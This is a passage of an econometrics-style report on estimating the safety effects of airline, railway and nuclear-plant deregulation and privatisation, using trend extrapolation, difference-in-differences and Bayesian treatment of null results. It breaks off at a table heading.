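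The trend also depends on how risk is measured. The average air journey grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978. Most of the danger is in take-off and landing, so longer journeys reduce deaths per passenger-mile by about a sixth even if each flight is as dangerous as before. That helps to explain why deaths per mile kept falling while accidents per departure did not. In a 2003 paper, Savage tracked fatal accidents per departure up to about 2002 and found that the rate again stayed near the 1960–78 trend, except around 1989 and 1990.

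Rates for each type of airline can also miss a change in what people fly on. After deregulation, jet airlines left many small towns and commuter airlines with small propeller aircraft replaced them. In 1979–85 the trunk airlines had 0.38 passenger deaths per million boardings and the 20 largest commuter airlines had 0.67. Rose's review describes how Oster and Zorn adjusted this comparison for 60 routes on which commuter airlines had replaced jets. The new flights made fewer stops, so passengers took off 1.30 times per trip on average instead of 1.59. The risk per trip was then 0.87 per million on the commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets. Both kinds of airline could have been getting safer while these passengers faced a 45 per cent higher risk. (Those who had previously driven were still safer in the air.)

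### Sorting accidents by cause

Researchers can avoid extrapolating a trend by using a kind of difference-in-differences. They compare accidents that neglect of maintenance or training could cause with accidents that airlines can do little about. The second group shows how safety was changing for other reasons, such as better airports or weather forecasts.

In Oster and Zorn's data for the established airlines, the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure fell by 71 per cent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54 per cent for all accidents. According to Rose's review, the rates for pilot error, air traffic control and collisions with other aircraft also fell by at least 54 per cent. Accidents caused by weather, unfastened seat belts and other factors must therefore have fallen by less as a group, which is the opposite of what critics of deregulation would predict.

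The result depends on how Oster and Zorn sorted the accidents, which they acknowledge took subjective judgement. They classified each accident by the event that set it off, and called it pilot error only if the error seemed undeniable, as when a crew tried to land without lowering the landing gear. If bad weather played a significant part, they usually put the accident under weather, even if the right action by the pilot would have prevented it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, often blames the crew in such cases. So if deregulation had put less experienced pilots in the cockpit and they had coped worse with storms, the extra accidents would have been counted under weather, which was supposed to be unaffected by deregulation. Rose notes that another analysis used the NTSB's own causes for fatal accidents and reached broadly similar conclusions,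 which is some reassurance.

By contrast, one regression shows a small but statistically significant adverse effect of deregulation on safety. It includes a time trend and an indicator for deregulation, and covers only accidents and incidents whose causes airlines could control.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem because they measure different things. Oster and Zorn compared averages for two periods whose midpoints are eight years apart. If accidents had kept falling by 8.2 per cent a year, as in the 1970s, they would have fallen by about 50 per cent in that time, so a fall of 54 per cent is only slightly better than the trend. The regression tests whether controllable accidents fell as fast as they had before. They could have fallen a great deal without keeping up that pace. The regression also includes incidents, whose reporting changed in the 1980s.

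Neither result is strong. The comparison by cause has the better design because it includes a comparison group of accidents, but the 71 per cent fall in equipment failures might have continued an earlier trend as more reliable jets replaced older aircraft. The regression allows for a trend, but its result depends on the assumed trend being correct.

### Railways in Britain and Japan

The most thorough use of extrapolation is in Evans's work on railways. In a 2007 study, Evans took the trends that British Rail had achieved from 1967 until privatisation, projected them to 2003, and used them as the yardstick for the privatised railway, which consisted of about 100 separate organisations. The OECD report, which Evans wrote, applies the same method to Japan. The model for each year's expected number of accidents is

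λₜ = αkₜ exp(βt),

where kₜ is the number of train-kilometres, β is the yearly trend and α sets the overall level. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, sets the main results for the two countries side by side. The table gives the numbers of accidents after privatisation.

| Type of accident | Earlier trend, per cent a year | Expected | Observed | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
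| Britain: fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains | −3.6 | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Britain: fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0 | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Britain: fatal collisions with road vehicles | −1.5 | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Britain: significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3 | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |
| Japan: all train accidents | −5.0 | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

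Every difference is negative, and two are too large to be due to chance, assuming the earlier trends would have continued. Evans calls the results strong evidence that privatisation did not make accidents more frequent, but does not claim that it made the railways safer.

That conclusion is fair for the most common types of accident. The British railways had between 12 and 28 per cent fewer significant train accidents than expected, with 95 per cent confidence. But the evidence is weak for fatal collisions and derailments, which people fear most. Only nine were observed and the expected number is uncertain, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2 times the expected rate. Privatisation could have doubled the rate without this being detectable in the study's results.

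The result for Japan depends heavily on the earlier trend. The estimated decline of 5.0 per cent a year has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the true decline was 5.8 per cent, the expected number of accidents over the next 20 years falls from 452 to about 390, and if it was 4.2 per cent, the number rises to about 520. At 6.7 per cent a year, the expected number would equal the number observed. When Evans fitted a single trend to the whole period and allowed for a jump at privatisation, the estimated drop in accidents was 18 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, again not significant.

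Some of the improvement in Japan came from a shift of traffic to the Shinkansen high-speed lines. These lines carried 5 per cent of train-kilometres in 1971 and 18 per cent in 2006, and they had only one accident in that time, when an earthquake derailed a train in 2004. The shift would cut the overall accident rate by about 13 per cent even if the conventional lines became no safer. Evans therefore repeated the analysis for the conventional lines alone. Their accident rate fell by 4.5 per cent a year before privatisation and 6.6 per cent a year afterwards, so excluding the Shinkansen did not change the conclusion.

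The Japanese data count every accident equally, whether or not anyone was hurt. In April 2005 a commuter train derailed at Amagasaki and killed 107 people, but the data show nine accidents for that fiscal year, half as many as the year before.

### What justifies extrapolation

Elvik, a Norwegian researcher quoted in the OECD report, calls the continuation of past trends "perhaps the most reasonable answer" to what would have happened without a reform, provided researchers have described them adequately. Evans adds a reason to trust this assumption for Britain's railways, where the trend reflects many improvements in equipment and management over several decades. A trend with many small causes should be steadier than one that depends on a few large ones, like the arrival of jets, which suggests that extrapolation is riskier for airlines than for railways.

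American railroads show that projecting an earlier safety trend can be misleading. Their safety had improved for decades but began to worsen in the mid-1960s, while prices were still regulated. Savage's 2003 paper attributes this to poor finances, which led the companies to neglect their track, and to heavier freight cars, which broke more rails. A projection made in 1965 would therefore have been badly wrong even without any reform. The rate of collisions and derailments caused by track defects then rose by two thirds between 1975 and 1978, just before deregulation, and by the early 2000s had fallen to a quarter of its peak. Deregulation looks very successful when compared with the late 1970s, but part of the improvement was a return to normal by the standards of the decades before 1965.

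This problem is probably common, because governments tend to reform industries that are in trouble. A crisis can make the last years before a reform unusually bad, and those years strongly influence the projected trend.

Continued regulation might also have gone badly in ways that can't be inferred from the past. McKenzie points out that fuel prices quadrupled within months in the late 1970s. If regulators had been slow to let fares rise, airlines' profits might have collapsed, and safety might have suffered. McKenzie also doubts that regulators would have kept all the new airlines out, since they had already begun to loosen their rules. Because some deregulation came before the 1978 Act, 1978 is not a clean dividing line. Savage dates the full process to 1978–83. If the reform began to affect airlines before 1978, the "before" period already contains some of its effect, and the comparison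 will tend to understate it.

Critics of British privatisation reject the statistical approach and argue from individual accidents. The journalist Christian Wolmar examined the crashes at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and Hatfield in 2000 and concluded that neither would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible but replies that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Nobody writes a report on the accidents a reform prevented, so a list of particular crashes will always make change look bad. That is a good reason to estimate the counterfactual statistically. But detailed accounts can show how a reform created a danger, such as confusion over who was responsible for the track, and nine fatal accidents in ten years are too few to show statistically that those accounts are wrong.

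New technology can also make a reform appear to have improved safety. In the decades before 2000, Britain had about four fatal accidents per decade in which a train passed a red signal. The railways then installed the Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train automatically at a red signal, and by the time of the OECD report there had been no such accident since Ladbroke Grove. The report attributes this to the new system, not to privatisation. Only about 11 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns were expected in 1994–2003, so a device that prevents four per decade removes more than a third of them. A study that extrapolated British Rail's trend into the 2010s would compare a railway that had the system with a projection based on one that did not. British Rail had studied a more elaborate automatic train protection system and found that the costs far exceeded the benefits,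 so it is hard to say what it would have installed, or when.

Few countries have the data for even this kind of analysis. Evans lists only Britain, Japan and the United States as having long, usable public records of railway accidents. In most other countries, the definitions changed or the records began too late. Some countries also reformed their railways so gradually that there is no obvious date at which to divide the record.

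### Safety rules that change at the same time

Governments often tighten safety rules when they loosen economic control of an industry. The FAA went on regulating American aviation safety, and McKenzie adds that closing the board that had controlled fares freed federal money and staff that could go to this work. Congress deregulated trucking in 1980, then passed laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986 that tightened vehicle standards, introduced a national driving licence for truckers and paid for more inspections. Savage observes that explicit safety rules had to replace the limits on entry, which had served as implicit safety rules by keeping out some dangerous firms.

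Let G stand for the strictness of safety regulation, and leave out any change in the trend for simplicity. The full model is then

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁t + B₂D + B₃G,

where B₃ is negative if stricter regulation reduces accidents. If researchers leave G out, their estimate of the reform's effect will be, on average,

B₂ + B₃g,

where g is how much stricter regulation became at the reform, after allowing for the trend. Whether B₃g is a bias or part of the answer depends on *why* regulation became stricter.

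Suppose a reform on its own raises the accident rate by 20 per cent, and new safety rules cut it by 25 per cent. Together they multiply the rate by 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, so a study that ignores the rules will find a 10 per cent fall instead of the 20 per cent rise it would find by controlling for them.

If the government would have introduced the rules anyway, they are a confounder and the second study is right. Without the reform, the accident rate would have fallen by 25 per cent, and the reform offset part of that fall. If the government introduced the rules because of the reform, they are one of its effects, and the first study correctly measures the effect of the whole package. Controlling for the rules would then hide part of that effect. If the reform accounts for half of the rules' effect on the logarithm of the accident rate, its total effect is 1.2 × √0.75 = 1.04, or 4 per cent more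 accidents.

The second study is still useful when the reform prompted the new safety rules, because it estimates what the reform would do in a country that did not tighten its rules.

Controlling for regulation is difficult in practice. If the new rules and the market reform begin in the same year, the variables for them are identical in the data, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Regulators also tend to hire inspectors after bad accidents, which may make inspections look harmful in a regression when they are not.

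### The commuter airline rules of 1978

American commuter airlines are a good example, because Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, the same year the FAA overhauled their safety rules. The new rules raised the requirements for pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and specified the minimum equipment for each flight. Passenger deaths on commuter airlines fell from 2.65 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Rose noted that most of the decline was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules could have affected.

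Savage attributes more of the improvement to the change in aircraft. In 1978 about three quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines, and by 1994 nearly three quarters had turboprops, which are safer. Airlines bought the larger turboprops because traffic had grown, and traffic had grown partly because deregulation led jet airlines to leave small towns. If so, some of the improvement was an indirect effect of deregulation.

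Figures from Oster (2012) help separate these explanations. The 20 largest commuter airlines were already doing what the revised rules required, so the rules should have made little difference to them. The table shows passenger deaths per million boardings.

| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

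In the first years after 1978, the death rate of the 20 largest airlines hardly changed, while the rates of the airlines that had to change their practices fell by 63 and 69 per cent. All of them went through deregulation at the same time, so neither deregulation alone nor a general trend towards safer flying is likely to explain the difference. The new safety rules probably caused much of the fall. The second drop came in the late 1980s, when the larger commuter airlines were getting better equipment, and the smallest airlines saw no such drop. That fits Savage's account of the aircraft, but for a later period.

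The numbers warrant some caution because deaths on small aircraft come in clusters, the last period is only three years long, and the smallest airlines had the most room to improve. The comparison is still more convincing than any single trend line because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the industry as a whole.

### Inspectors and money on the railways

The new regulation affected all of Britain's railways, so no part of them can serve as a comparison group. The Railway Inspectorate, the government body that oversees railway safety, had 31 staff at the end of 1988, 71 just before privatisation in 1994 and 186 by March 2002. The OECD report attributes most of the long-run increase to the restructuring, which gave inspectors many more companies and safety documents to check, but it attributes the early growth partly to serious accidents in the late 1980s. Some of the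 extra inspection would therefore have come without privatisation, and some began before the date Evans used to divide the record.

American railroads show that the effects of a market reform and of safety regulation may be impossible to separate. Congress let the Federal Railroad Administration set track standards in 1970, and inspections increased sharply from 1978. Railroads spent more on their track from 1982, after deregulation had improved their finances. From then until the mid-1990s, inspections and spending rose and fell together so closely that Savage saw little hope of estimating how much each contributed to the fall in accidents.

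The railroads credited the improvement to their better finances. The regulators replied that the companies "simply had the money" to do what inspectors had been telling them to do. Both could be right. A bankrupt railroad may be unable to afford track repairs however often inspectors visit, and a profitable one may prefer to spend the money elsewhere unless inspectors visit. If so, the improvement needed both money and inspections, and dividing the credit between them would be a mistake because removing either would have lost most of the gain.

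The same could be true of Britain. Privatisation there came with an inspectorate several times its former size, so Evans's results cannot show what would have happened if the inspectorate had stayed at 31 people.

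## Comparing nuclear plants that were sold with plants that were not

Utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors and kept the rest under price regulation. Researchers could therefore compare the sold reactors with a large group of similar ones that did not go through the reform, which they could not do for airlines and railways. If better training made all reactors safer in 2003, the improvement would also appear at the reactors that utilities kept, and researchers could subtract it. They would not have to assume that the safety trend from before the sales would have continued.

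Lei, Tsai and Kleit (2017), in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity*, point out that the main studies group sold reactors with reactors that a utility transferred to its own unregulated subsidiary. The transferred reactors began to sell power at market prices but stayed in the same corporate group.

### The estimator

Let B be a group's rate of unsafe events before the sales and A its rate afterwards, with s for sold plants and k for kept ones. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the kept plants from the change at the sold plants:

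effect = (Aₛ − Bₛ) − (Aₖ − Bₖ).

Suppose the event rate fell from 1.2 to 0.7 per reactor-year at the sold plants, and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the kept plants. The estimated effect of the sales is −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2 events per reactor-year. Comparing only the sold plants before and after the sales would give an estimate of −0.5, and comparing the two groups only after the sales would give zero.

For counts of events, researchers can compare ratios instead. Here the ratio is (0.7/1.2) / (0.7/1.0) = 0.83, or 17 per cent fewer events. If the four counts are a, b, c and d, the standard error of its logarithm is

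SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

This comparison uses two more counts than a before-and-after comparison, which adds random error. Detecting a 20 per cent fall with 80 per cent power takes about 2,550 events, four times as many. But the estimate is unaffected by anything that changes safety by the same proportion at all reactors. If every firm were reformed on the same date, no amount of data could separate the reform's effect from such changes.

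### What has to be true of the two groups

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two groups' average event rates must have been going to move in parallel if nobody had sold a plant, though one group can be safer than the other at the start. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) makes clear that this is still extrapolation, because researchers assume that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. That is usually safer than assuming that an accident rate would have kept falling at the same speed, but it can still be wrong.

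The half of the plants that were sold were not chosen at random. Whether a utility sold its reactors depended partly on state law, so the sold and unsold plants were in different places. They could also have differed in design, size and past performance. Hausman's study of the sales controls for differences in technology and size.

Past performance is the most worrying of these differences. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, cite research that found that the risk of unplanned outages after the Three Mile Island accident fell most at the plants where it had been highest. If the sold plants started out with worse records, they might have improved faster under any owner.

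The choice between comparing differences and comparing ratios can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the kept plants went from 2 events per reactor-year to 1, and the sold plants from 3 to 1.75. The rate fell by 1.25 at the sold plants and by 1 at the kept plants, so the sales seem to have prevented 0.25 events per reactor-year. But the rate at the kept plants halved. If the rate at the sold plants had also halved, it would have been 1.5, so by ratios the sales seem to have raised it by 17 per cent. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that this choice is harmless essentially only when the treatment is as good as random, when outcomes would have been stable over time without it, or when the population is a mixture of these two cases. Reactor safety was improving and the sales were not random, so researchers have to justify their choice.

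Researchers usually check whether safety was following parallel trends in the two groups before the sales. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have low statistical power. Suppose each group had 250 unsafe events in the ten years before the sales, and the rate was already falling 2 percentage points a year faster at the plants later sold. A test would detect this difference in trend about one time in ten. If the difference continued for ten years after the sales, it would look as if the sales had reduced unsafe events by 18 per cent.

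The date of a sale may also not match when incentives changed. FirstEnergy took its Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania out of price regulation in 1998 but did not finish transferring it to a subsidiary until 2006. Lei and colleagues also found five reactors that left price regulation without any sale or transfer, though four of them returned to it in 2007. Some plants that were not sold also had strong reasons to avoid outages. California's regulator agreed in 1988 to pay a fixed price for the output of the Diablo Canyon plant, far above its running costs, and Taylor and Wolak report that other states adopted similar schemes. These cases reduce the difference in incentives between the two groups, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

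Because plants were sold in different years, researchers can more easily separate the effect of the sales from that of any single national event. But the standard regression partly compares newly sold plants with plants sold earlier, which is misleading if the earlier sales are still reducing events. Suppose the earlier group goes from 0.8 events a year to 0.6, while the newly sold group goes from 1.0 to 0.9. Both sales reduced events, but in this comparison the later sale appears to have added 0.1 a year. Economists understood this flaw well only after the main nuclear studies had appeared. Most comparisons can use the large group of plants that were never sold, which limits the bias.

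Counting reactors also overstates the amount of evidence. States and a few large companies made the important decisions, so the results at 50 sold reactors are not independent. If one company changes its maintenance policy, the results may change at all its plants.

### The effect on output

The clearest effect of the sales was on how much electricity the reactors produced, which is easier to study than safety because output can be measured at every reactor every day. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter, and they valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that they used monthly data from 1970 to 2009, and that higher operating and investment costs offset about 14 per cent of the additional revenue. *Deregulation,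 Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) reports that the gains were similar across reactors of different types, manufacturers and ages, so a difference in design is less likely to explain them.

Karney (2019) replicated the finding in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, using more years of data and different specifications. Environmental rules that took effect around the same time also raised nuclear output, but they did not explain the effect of the sales.

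Reliability did not improve everywhere after market reform. Benson extended the analysis to nearly all the world's commercial reactors and found large improvements in the United States and Canada but modest or no improvement elsewhere. Britain liberalised its power industry early and thoroughly, yet its reactors lost 13.3 per cent of potential output to unplanned problems in 2009–2018, compared with 1.9 per cent in the United States. Most British reactors have an unusual gas-cooled design, so the comparison is not a fair test of the British reform. It is still a reason not to assume that American estimates of the effects on output or safety apply in other countries.

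More output also changes what the safety figures mean. A reactor that runs for more of the year has more time for something to go wrong. If its output rises by 10 per cent and it has the same number of unsafe events a year, it has 9 per cent fewer per kilowatt-hour, but people who live near the plant care more about the number per year.

Some of the extra output came from running reactors at higher power. Lei and colleagues found that owners of deregulated reactors were more than twice as likely as owners of regulated ones to apply for a "power uprate", which is permission to exceed a reactor's original power limit. The largest kind of uprate can add up to 20 per cent. For boiling water reactors, one of the two American types, owners of reactors that were eventually deregulated applied for none of the largest uprates in 1991–98 and twelve in 1999–2012. Owners of reactors that stayed regulated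 applied for two in the first period and three in the second.

An uprate often uses up design margins that engineers now consider larger than necessary. The NRC has to approve it, and the work can include new equipment that makes the plant safer. But if the uprate leaves less time or spare capacity to deal with a failure, each failure becomes more likely to damage the core, and counting failures would not reveal that added risk.

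### The effect on safety

Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare the safety of sold and kept plants. The sold plants improved on four measures:

- initiating events, which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, which the NRC takes over more serious violations
- the radiation exposure of workers

Hausman concludes in the published abstract that safety improved, but is more cautious in an article for a general audience, describing the record at competitive plants as "if anything, better" and the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are infrequent. The results held up when Hausman changed the statistical specification.

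Four measures that move in the same direction are more convincing than one, especially since their weaknesses differ. Plants can't easily hide an emergency shutdown, whereas enforcement actions depend on what inspectors find and how they respond. But the measures come from the same reactors and owners, so they are not four independent tests. Radiation exposure could also fall without any change in the risk of an accident if the new owners shortened refuelling and maintenance outages, when workers receive most of their dose.

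Hausman proposes that competitive owners improved management and maintenance because they lose more money than regulated utilities when a reactor stops, and that these improvements both raised output and reduced unsafe events. This explanation fits the output results well.

High prices can also give an owner a reason to take risks. Taylor and Wolak put a nuclear plant's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and average wholesale prices at $50 to $60. During the summer of 2011, prices in Texas reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour above its running costs, as much as it does in three ordinary days. Its owner would be tempted to postpone a shutdown that safety required, while a regulated utility would gain little from doing so.

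Such hours are rare, so a few bad decisions would hardly affect an average over many years. Those decisions might even improve the record, since an owner who keeps a plant running despite a warning sign avoids an unplanned power change that day. Taylor and Wolak give no evidence that owners have behaved this way. But Hausman's results can't rule it out, because they mostly reflect how plants run on ordinary days.

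### The replication and the missing two years

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for initiating events and identified several problems with the methods and data. After they corrected these, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was "robustly insignificant". Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded in the same volume of the journal. The dispute is about initiating events and does not affect the results for fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure.

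Leaving out two years of data should reduce power only slightly. With nine years of data on each side of the sales and a constant rate of events, dropping two of the later years raises the standard error by about 7 per cent. That alone would make a result lose significance only if it had barely been significant to begin with. So either the corrected result was already marginal, or the sold plants did unusually well relative to the others in 2008 and 2009.

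An invented example shows how the second possibility could arise. Suppose each group has 35 emergency shutdowns a year for the nine years before the sales, and the unsold plants continue at that rate for the nine years after. The sold plants have 15 per cent fewer in seven of the later years and 50 per cent fewer in the other two.

| Data used | Estimated effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
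| All years | 23% fewer shutdowns | 39% fewer to 3% fewer |
| Without the two unusual years | 15% fewer shutdowns | 33% fewer to 8% more |

The first result is statistically significant and the second is not. The difference arises because the record of almost 1,200 shutdowns included about 25 that did not happen. The two estimates are still compatible. Most of the effect remains in the second row, though with more uncertainty, so it would be misleading to say only that it "disappeared".

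Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found that removing less than 1 per cent of the data could overturn the results of several economics papers. This happens when an effect is small compared with the variation in the data, even without errors, extreme outliers or a faulty model. Ordinary standard errors don't reveal the problem. The paper advises more caution in applying such results to other populations, but doesn't recommend discarding them.

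Choosing which years to remove after seeing the data can also mislead. Removing the most favourable of the 36 possible pairs in nine years of data will weaken almost any result. Excluding 2008 and 2009 is a stronger criticism if there is an independent reason to think those years were unusual, but Hausman's explanation does not provide one. If lost revenue drives the effect, it should have been strong in 2008, when wholesale power prices were high, and weaker in 2009, when they fell sharply.

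The evidence that the sales reduced emergency shutdowns is therefore fragile. The claim that the sales did not cause a large increase is better supported, because neither Hausman nor Lei and Tsai report one.

### Other changes that came with the sales

Even a perfect comparison of sold and kept plants would measure the combined effect of everything that changed when a plant was sold. One of the largest changes was that ownership became more concentrated. According to Davis and Wolfram, most companies owned only one or two reactors during the industry's first four decades. Taylor and Wolak report that 101 utilities owned a share of a nuclear plant at the end of 1991. By 2012, ten companies owned more than 70 per cent of the capacity, and the number of companies operating plants had fallen from 45 in 1995 to 25. The largest, Exelon, produced about a fifth of the country's nuclear electricity.

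The sales thus increased competition in selling power but concentrated the ownership of reactors. If m is the effect of market prices on the log of the event rate and f is the effect of joining a large fleet, the comparison estimates roughly m + f. An estimate of −0.2 could mean that each change lowered the event rate by about 10 per cent, or that market prices raised it by 10 per cent and joining a large fleet lowered it by 26 per cent.

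There are good reasons to think f matters. A company with many reactors can use the same procedures at all of them and apply what it learns at one plant to the rest. Exelon marketed its "Exelon way" of running reactors and contracted to operate plants that belonged to another company. Large owners also have more to lose if an accident at one reactor leads the government to close them all. Exelon would lose a fifth of the industry's output, far more than a company with a single reactor.

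France's record is a reason not to attribute reliability to concentrated ownership alone. A single national company owned the French reactors, which were once more reliable than American ones. Researchers in the early 1990s attributed this partly to standard designs and shared learning. But in Benson's figures for 2009–2018, French reactors were available for 75 per cent of their potential output and American ones for 91 per cent.

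Some reactors could help separate the two effects. A transfer to a utility's own unregulated subsidiary changed the market without necessarily changing the fleet. When Carolina Power & Light merged with Florida Progress in 2000, its reactors joined a larger fleet without being sold to a competitive power producer. Comparing these cases with ordinary sales would be informative, but it would divide a small number of unsafe events among more groups.

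The electricity grid changed too. In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai examined reports from 104 reactors for 1990–2011. After a region created a competitive wholesale market, its reactors became more likely to suffer grid faults that shut them down or cut off their outside power. The increase came from unexpected disturbances as grid operators moved more power over longer distances, and it was most noticeable in summer. Tsai found no sign that companies had neglected their power lines.

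A reactor needs power to cool its core after it shuts down, so grid failures affect its safety. In the NRC's precursor analysis, two losses of grid power accounted for most of the risk in a recent decade. Reactors that stayed with utilities faced the same grid faults if they were in a region with a competitive market. Comparing sold plants with these reactors therefore leaves out some of the harm that the market reform may have done. The comparison estimates the effect of selling a plant, which is only part of the effect of restructuring the electricity industry.

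### Results under a strict regulator

The NRC regulated both the plants that were sold and those that were not, so changes in its rules are less likely to confound this comparison than a before-and-after study. Strict regulation still affects the size of the measured effect, because an owner that would prefer to do less must still meet the legal minimum.

A minimum standard also hides harm more than it hides improvement. Suppose the rules effectively limit each plant to one unsafe event a year, and every plant is at that limit before the sales. Half of the new owners then bring the rate down to 0.8. The others would let it rise to 1.5, but the regulator holds them to 1. The average falls to 0.9, so a study finds that the sales made the plants 10 per cent safer. Without the limit, the same owners with the same incentives would have raised the average to 1.15, making the plants 15 per cent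 less safe.

Hausman's data are some evidence against an extreme version of this. If many new owners had been pushing against the limit, the NRC should have taken more enforcement actions against them, and Hausman found fewer. But inspectors can enforce standards only for what they can observe, and a few careless owners might not change the average much.

Hausman stresses that the proposed benefit of competition also depends on the NRC's power to shut an unsafe plant. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and a forced shutdown would cost a competitive owner $60 million. If skipping the repair creates a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown, the expected loss is $30 million and the owner makes the repair. If the regulator is weak and the chance is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is $3 million and the owner saves money by waiting. A utility that can charge its customers for the repair has less reason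 to wait, so selling the plant could reduce safety if the regulator is weak, though it could improve safety if the regulator is strict.

American plants also answer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in December 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO trains staff, shares lessons from accidents and near misses, and sends teams to evaluate each plant. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 evaluations. At an annual meeting, its president shows the chief executives how all their companies rank, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment".

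INPO cannot legally close a plant, but it can put great pressure on an owner. Taylor and Wolak describe how it repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant and managers resisted its recommendations. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and safety and reliability improved.

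The companies accept this because an accident at any plant threatens them all. Other fuels can replace nuclear power, so after a disaster the public could demand that every reactor close. INPO may also make the effect of the sales look smaller than it was. If a new owner finds a better way to maintain a pump and INPO passes it on, the kept plants improve too, and difference-in-differences subtracts their improvement from the estimated effect. The method assumes that a sale affects only the plant sold, which is unlikely in an industry organised to share what it learns.

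Finally, the new owners had ample money. Hausman notes that nuclear plants in competitive markets had earned very large operating profits, because they cost far less to run than the competing coal and gas plants. These high margins made each day of lost output very expensive for the new owners. They also mean that the study tests competition combined with high margins, and provides little evidence about firms whose margins competition has reduced.

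## How far a null result should change a belief

Most studies of deregulation and privatisation have ended in a null result. Such a result is evidence against an effect to the extent that the study would have found the effect if it existed, and Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much it should change a belief. Supporters of reform often treat null results as proof of safety, and critics answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but neither position is right as a general rule.

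### The Bayes factor of a null result

The theorem multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. If a reform really made an industry more dangerous, a study misses this with probability 1 − power. If the reform had no effect, the usual test comes out non-significant 95 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor of a null result is therefore

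(1 − power) / 0.95.

Someone who thinks harm is as likely as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. If the study had 20 per cent power, a null result multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, and belief in harm falls from 50 to 46 per cent. With 80 per cent power, the factor is 0.21 and belief falls to 17 per cent. Golbe's early airline study, with power of about 13 per cent, would lower the same person's belief to 48 per cent.

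How far a null result should lower a belief in harm depends on the size of the harm, since the same study has different power against a small effect and a large one. For each stated increase in accidents, the table gives the belief that remains after a null result, starting from 50 per cent and with no effect as the only alternative. It assumes equal exposure before and after the reform.

| Record | 20% more accidents | 50% more | Twice as many |
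|---|---|---|---|
| 624 accidents of all kinds | 29% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 120 fatal accidents | 47% | 30% | 5% |
| 10 major crashes | 50% | 49% | 48% |

A null result from the ten crashes should barely change a belief, even the belief that the risk doubled. A null result from the 624 accidents nearly rules out a 50 per cent increase, but only if chance is the sole source of error. If unrelated influences typically shift the accident rate by 10 per cent from one period to the next, a null result from a test that allows for this leaves the probability of a 20 per cent increase at 46 per cent instead of 29 per cent, and that of a 50 per cent increase at 24 per cent instead of under 1 per cent.

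### Intervals and equivalence tests

The verdict "not significant" discards most of what a study found. In Evans's analysis of British rail privatisation, nine fatal collisions, derailments and overruns occurred where the earlier trend predicted 10.8. The log of the rate ratio is −0.18, with a standard error of about 0.50 once the uncertainty of the trend is included. A better Bayes factor uses the estimate itself:

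exp((z₀² − z₁²) / 2),

where z₀ is the distance in standard errors from the estimate to no effect, and z₁ is the distance to the suspected effect. Evans's estimate is 0.37 standard errors from no effect and 1.76 from a doubling, so the factor is 0.23, and a 50 per cent belief that privatisation doubled these accidents falls to 19 per cent. Someone told only that the result was not significant would have stopped at 43 per cent.

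A null result can also strengthen a belief. If the estimated ratio had been 1.8 with the same standard error, the result would still have been null, but the belief in a doubling should have risen to 66 per cent.

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the effect sizes that a study could not reject, so it shows whether a finding of "no effect" reflects a small effect or too little data. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a change would matter, say a rise of 25 per cent (a ratio of 1.25) or a matching fall (a ratio of 0.8). They then presume that the true effect is at least that large and see whether the data can reject this. At the 5 per cent level, they can conclude that the reform's effect is smaller than that if the whole 90 per cent interval lies between 0.8 and 1.25. People who worry only about harm can ignore the lower limit. A small study rarely finds an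 effect, so it tends to favour the reform in the ordinary test, but it fails an equivalence test because its interval is too wide.

The table applies this to three of Evans's results, none significant by the usual test. The intervals are approximate and are based on the assumption that the old trends would have continued.

| Accidents after privatisation | Rate ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
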